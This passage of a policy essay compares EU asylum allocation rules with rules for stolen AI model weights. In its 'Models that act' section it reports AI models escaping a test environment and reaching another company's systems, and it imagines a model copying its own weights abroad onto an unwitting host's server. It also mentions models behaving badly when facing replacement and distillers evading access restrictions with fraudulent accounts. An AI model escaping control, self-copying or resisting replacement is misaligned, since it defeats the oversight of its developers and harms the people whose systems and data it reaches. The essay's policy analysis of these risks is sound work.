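Decisions on requests fell by 24% in 2025, which EUAA takes as a sign that fewer people were moving on to other countries. Asylum applications also fell. The new rules can't have caused the drop in decisions because they didn't yet apply. It is too early to know whether the longer deadlines and the loss of support will change what people do.

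### Why people move on

Interviews suggest that people choose a country for several reasons at once. *Deciding Where to Go* (Crawley and Hagen-Zanker, 2019) draws on interviews with Syrians, Eritreans and Nigerians, whose choices depended on what they believed about protection, family reunification and jobs in each country, and on whom they knew there. Many changed their plans on the way. *Stuck in Transit* (Brekke and Brochmann, 2015) studies Eritreans who had arrived in Italy and links their onward journeys to differences between countries in housing, welfare and work.

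The chance of getting asylum also differs between countries. In 2016 Italy gave protection to more than 90% of the Afghans whose claims it decided, while Bulgaria gave it to fewer than 5%. An Afghan in Bulgaria therefore had a strong reason to leave even without relatives elsewhere. Differences between the applicants may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

None of this research can isolate the effect of the first-entry rule, because nobody knows how many people would have made the same journey without it. Suppose 100 people arrive in a border state, and 60 of them would go on to another country if the law let them apply anywhere. Under the first-entry rule, 55 go on, and 20 of those avoid giving their fingerprints so that nobody can send them back. The rule has prevented five journeys, made the other 55 unauthorised and given 20 people a reason to hide. The statistics would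 include some of the 55 but couldn't show that almost all of them would have gone anyway.

The EU's treatment of people who fled Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 gives some idea of what happens without the rule. They received temporary protection and could in practice choose a country. Germany, Poland and Czechia have taken in the most, and Poland and Czechia already had large Ukrainian communities. The refugees were still spread unevenly, but hardly anyone had to travel unlawfully to reach relatives or a job. Other groups might spread out differently, because Ukrainians could enter the EU without a visa and some of these countries are close to Ukraine.

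The allocation rule therefore seems much better at explaining why so many journeys are unauthorised, and why some people avoid the authorities, than at explaining where people want to live. Access rules for AI may work similarly. For example, distillers used fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's restriction on China.

### People and weights compared

Model weights differ from people in ways that change what a rule has to do, so it would be wrong to use Germany's 13% or 22% to forecast what share of stolen models a government could recover.

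| Question | A person | Model weights | Consequence for a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens at a border? | The person leaves one country and enters another | The original stays and a copy appears elsewhere | It must cover copying as well as export |
| How many places at once? | One | Any number | Several states may have duties at the same time |
| Who decides on the move? | Usually the person | Whoever holds a copy | Incentives and penalties must target holders |
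| Who can object to removal? | The person, who has human rights | The holder, who may have rights to property, privacy or free speech | Deleting a file can be quick, but searching for it needs legal authority |
| Does identity last? | Yes, even if the person changes name | Not clearly, since further training can produce a different model | It must define how much change ends responsibility |
| What would put things right? | A transfer back | Deletion of every unauthorised copy | Most of the effort should come before a copy leaves |

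Stolen weights can be copied again, so the percentage of copies deleted is a poor measure of enforcement. If police find 90 of 100 people who have moved without permission, ten are left, but if investigators delete 90 of 100 stolen copies of Heron, the ten remaining holders can make nine more each and have 100 again by the evening. Deleting some of the copies still has some value, because it may remove those on the largest servers or those that dangerous people are using.

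The first-entry rule also has no good equivalent for model weights. It depends on a person crossing a border at a particular time, often in front of officials who can take fingerprints. A file can pass through cables in five countries in under a second, and no customs officer records its arrival. Even if Heron's first foreign copy went to C, that wouldn't justify making C responsible for a different copy that the developer later sent straight to D.

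Eurodac works because officials can fingerprint people who apply for asylum or housing, but someone with a stolen model never has to show it to an official. Technical fingerprints for models help only after an investigator has access to a suspect copy or its answers.

Dublin's deadlines make sense for people but not for model weights. Germany becomes responsible for the woman from Italy after a failed transfer because she might otherwise never get a decision on her claim. A file has no claim to decide, so a duty to delete a stolen copy doesn't need to expire after six months or three years, and an expiry date would only reward the holder for hiding the copy.

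Motives also affect which remedies work. Better housing in Italy might persuade some asylum seekers to stay there, but a better data centre would not keep Heron in C, because a file gains nothing from it. The nearest equivalent is to give potential holders a lawful way to get what they want, such as remote access on terms they can rely on. That may help with companies, but probably not with intelligence services.

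If a company in F trains a stolen copy of Heron for another year, a court must decide whether it is still Heron, a question of identity that asylum officials rarely face. The EU's one-third test could determine when a modifier becomes a provider, but it would be a bad test for theft because a thief could escape the consequences by training the model for long enough. A better test for the duty to delete would be whether the new model still depends on weights taken without permission.

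### Lessons from asylum that still apply

One part of the Dublin system could transfer to weights almost unchanged: an ordered list of criteria with a fallback at the end. Heron could face five sets of rules or none because each state chose its own connecting factor. If states agreed on an order, they could assign the main duty for each copy like this:

1. If a company holds the copy lawfully, the state where that copy sits is responsible.
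2. If someone stole the copy, the state of the company that lost it must lead the search.
3. If nobody knows who lost it, the state that first finds it must secure it and inform the others.

The second criterion would cover the theft from C's data centre, so C would have to lead the search if its host had lost the file, and A would have to help. Other states could still have duties, such as shutting down a copy on their territory. The list would prevent long arguments about who should start, which matters because copies can spread within hours.

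A state may not act even when the rules make it responsible. Border states have often had little reason to apply the Dublin rules, because each arrival they register may become their responsibility. In December 2015 the European Commission began legal action against Greece, Croatia and Italy for failing to fingerprint arrivals properly. If Italy doesn't reply in time to a German request to take someone, the law treats it as having accepted, but Germany still can't complete the transfer if Italy won't let the person in.

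Most governments see responsibility for asylum seekers as a burden and try to have fewer cases, but a copy of a leading model is valuable, so C would probably be glad to have it and reluctant only to pay for guarding it. A could therefore put pressure on C by refusing to let its developers send any more models until C improved its inspections, whereas threatening to send Italy fewer asylum seekers would put no pressure on Italy. The threat would work only while C still needed new models from A, and it would come too late to protect the copy that C had already lost.

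Lessons from asylum rules that people ignore also apply to model weights, with some caution. The Dublin system assigns people to countries they may never have wanted to live in, and for years it dealt with those who moved on mainly by sending them back. The reform adds heavier penalties but also gives more weight to a person's ties, for example by recognising diplomas and families formed on the journey. A rule on weights could likewise combine penalties with exceptions for users who have good reasons for access. A Canadian hospital that can rely on lawful access to Fable 5 has less reason to look for an unofficial copy. The asylum figures can't show how large that effect would be, because a hospital can switch to another model much more easily than a refugee can replace a family.

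The burden would also be uneven in a different way. Under the first-entry rule, Italy and Greece have more work because of where they are, whatever they do. If the origin state were responsible for weights, most of the work would fall on the United States and China, whose companies also earn most of the money. This seems fairer, although both countries might still object to paying for harm abroad. A rule based on where copies are stored could be harsher on small countries that host large data centres for foreign customers.

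One way to deal with this could be to adapt the EU's solidarity pool, which bases each state's contribution equally on its population and economic output. A country with 4% of the EU's population and 6% of its economic output would owe 5% of the total, or €21 million if it paid its whole share of the 2026 pool in money. An agreement on model weights could instead base contributions on revenue from AI and spend the money on inspectors and secure hardware for poorer host states. That would do more good than "relocating" copies, because sending Heron from C to a less crowded country leaves both countries with a copy to guard unless C can prove that it has deleted its own.

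### Models that act

The comparison above assumes that a person always decides where weights go. That assumption became less reliable in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models obtained some private data, but it doesn't report that any weights left the company. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that was mainly responsible, but its summary doesn't expressly say that no copy got out. In *…but have the weights left the server?*, the Substack commentator therealartificialintelligence wanted OpenAI to show that none had, while accepting that an escaped copy didn't seem very likely. So there is no public evidence that any weights moved, and the incident is better evidence about models' ability to get past security than about models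 copying themselves.

People disagree about how far the models acted on their own. OpenAI described dangerous actions that no human had directed. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that the social scientist Hannes Cools objected to this description because people had decided to switch off certain safeguards. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an engineer may choose weak safeguards without choosing any of the steps that a model then takes.

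A rule about responsibility doesn't require settling the argument. OpenAI chose the tests and the safeguards, so on the control view it should answer for what followed. The EU's Code of Practice takes the same approach to weights, since it treats a transfer by the model itself like a theft by a person.

If a model copied its own weights to another country, it would combine features of people and files that are hard to regulate. Like a person, it could cross the border without anyone deciding to send it, and like a file, it would leave the original in place. Penalties for theft would deter no one, because no person would have taken the weights. The copy might not even have a willing holder, if it ran on a server whose owner hadn't noticed it.

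An escaped copy would still need hardware. A person can live unnoticed in a large city, while a model the size of Kimi K3 needs a powerful server that somebody owns and supplies with electricity. This strengthens the case for duties on hosts. A host that checks for unexplained workloads could find an escaped copy without knowing whether it has motives or what they are.

### Whether deleting a model could wrong it

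Asylum law protects people from some transfers because of what might happen to them. Model weights have no such protection today, but some philosophers think that AI systems could develop interests that matter for their own sake, and that a few systems may already have them.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman recommend that developers of the most advanced systems store enough information to reconstruct them later. If people came to believe that they had treated a system badly, they could then run it again and try to make up for it, which would be impossible if the last copy had been deleted.

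Bostrom and Shulman are much more cautious about copying. Societies can offer everyone a vote, basic support and the freedom to have children partly because people reproduce slowly. A digital mind that could make a million copies in a day could win an election or use up a welfare budget. They conclude that a society which gave such minds rights would have to limit their copying or change how it allocates votes and benefits. So even people who take the moral status of AI seriously have reason to support controls on copying.

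Their argument doesn't clearly protect a stolen copy either. If A's developer still has Heron's weights, deleting the identical file in F destroys no information needed to reconstruct the model. The case is harder if the copy in F has stored notes and conversations that exist nowhere else, or if the thieves have trained it into a different model. If those differences mattered morally, investigators could save one sealed copy of the altered model before deleting the rest.

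How the copies are treated while they run also matters. If Heron could suffer, a criminal who ran 1,000 copies in bad conditions might cause 1,000 times as much harm as running one would, which would be another reason to stop unauthorised copying. If the copies had good lives, switching them off might deprive them of something. Nobody knows how to tell whether the copies would suffer, have good lives, or neither.

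In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the possible welfare of models, the value of older models to users and researchers, and safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to keep a model running or to preserve every copy, so the company could ask a court to order the deletion of a stolen copy without breaking the promise.

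Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, takes the opposite view. In *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025), he wrote that there was no evidence that current models are conscious, and he called work on their welfare premature and dangerous. He worried that people would campaign for AI rights because a system merely seemed conscious, and he wanted developers to avoid creating that impression. On this view, deleting Heron raises questions only about property and evidence.

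A separate objection to preserving weights for a model's sake is that a stored file does no calculations, so if anything has experiences, it is presumably the running model, not the file. But Bostrom and Shulman's case depends on the chance to run the model again, so it doesn't require the file to have experiences.

In practice, the disagreement matters most when someone must decide whether to delete the last copy of a model. Suppose A's regulator decides that Heron is too dangerous to exist. Suleyman's view gives no reason to spare it, while Bostrom and Shulman's view favours sealing one copy in a secure archive. Storage would be cheap, but if the file had a 1% chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within 50 years would be about 40%. That risk is probably acceptable for an ordinary retired model, but if the model could help someone cause a pandemic, the danger to people seems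 a much stronger consideration than an interest the model may not have.
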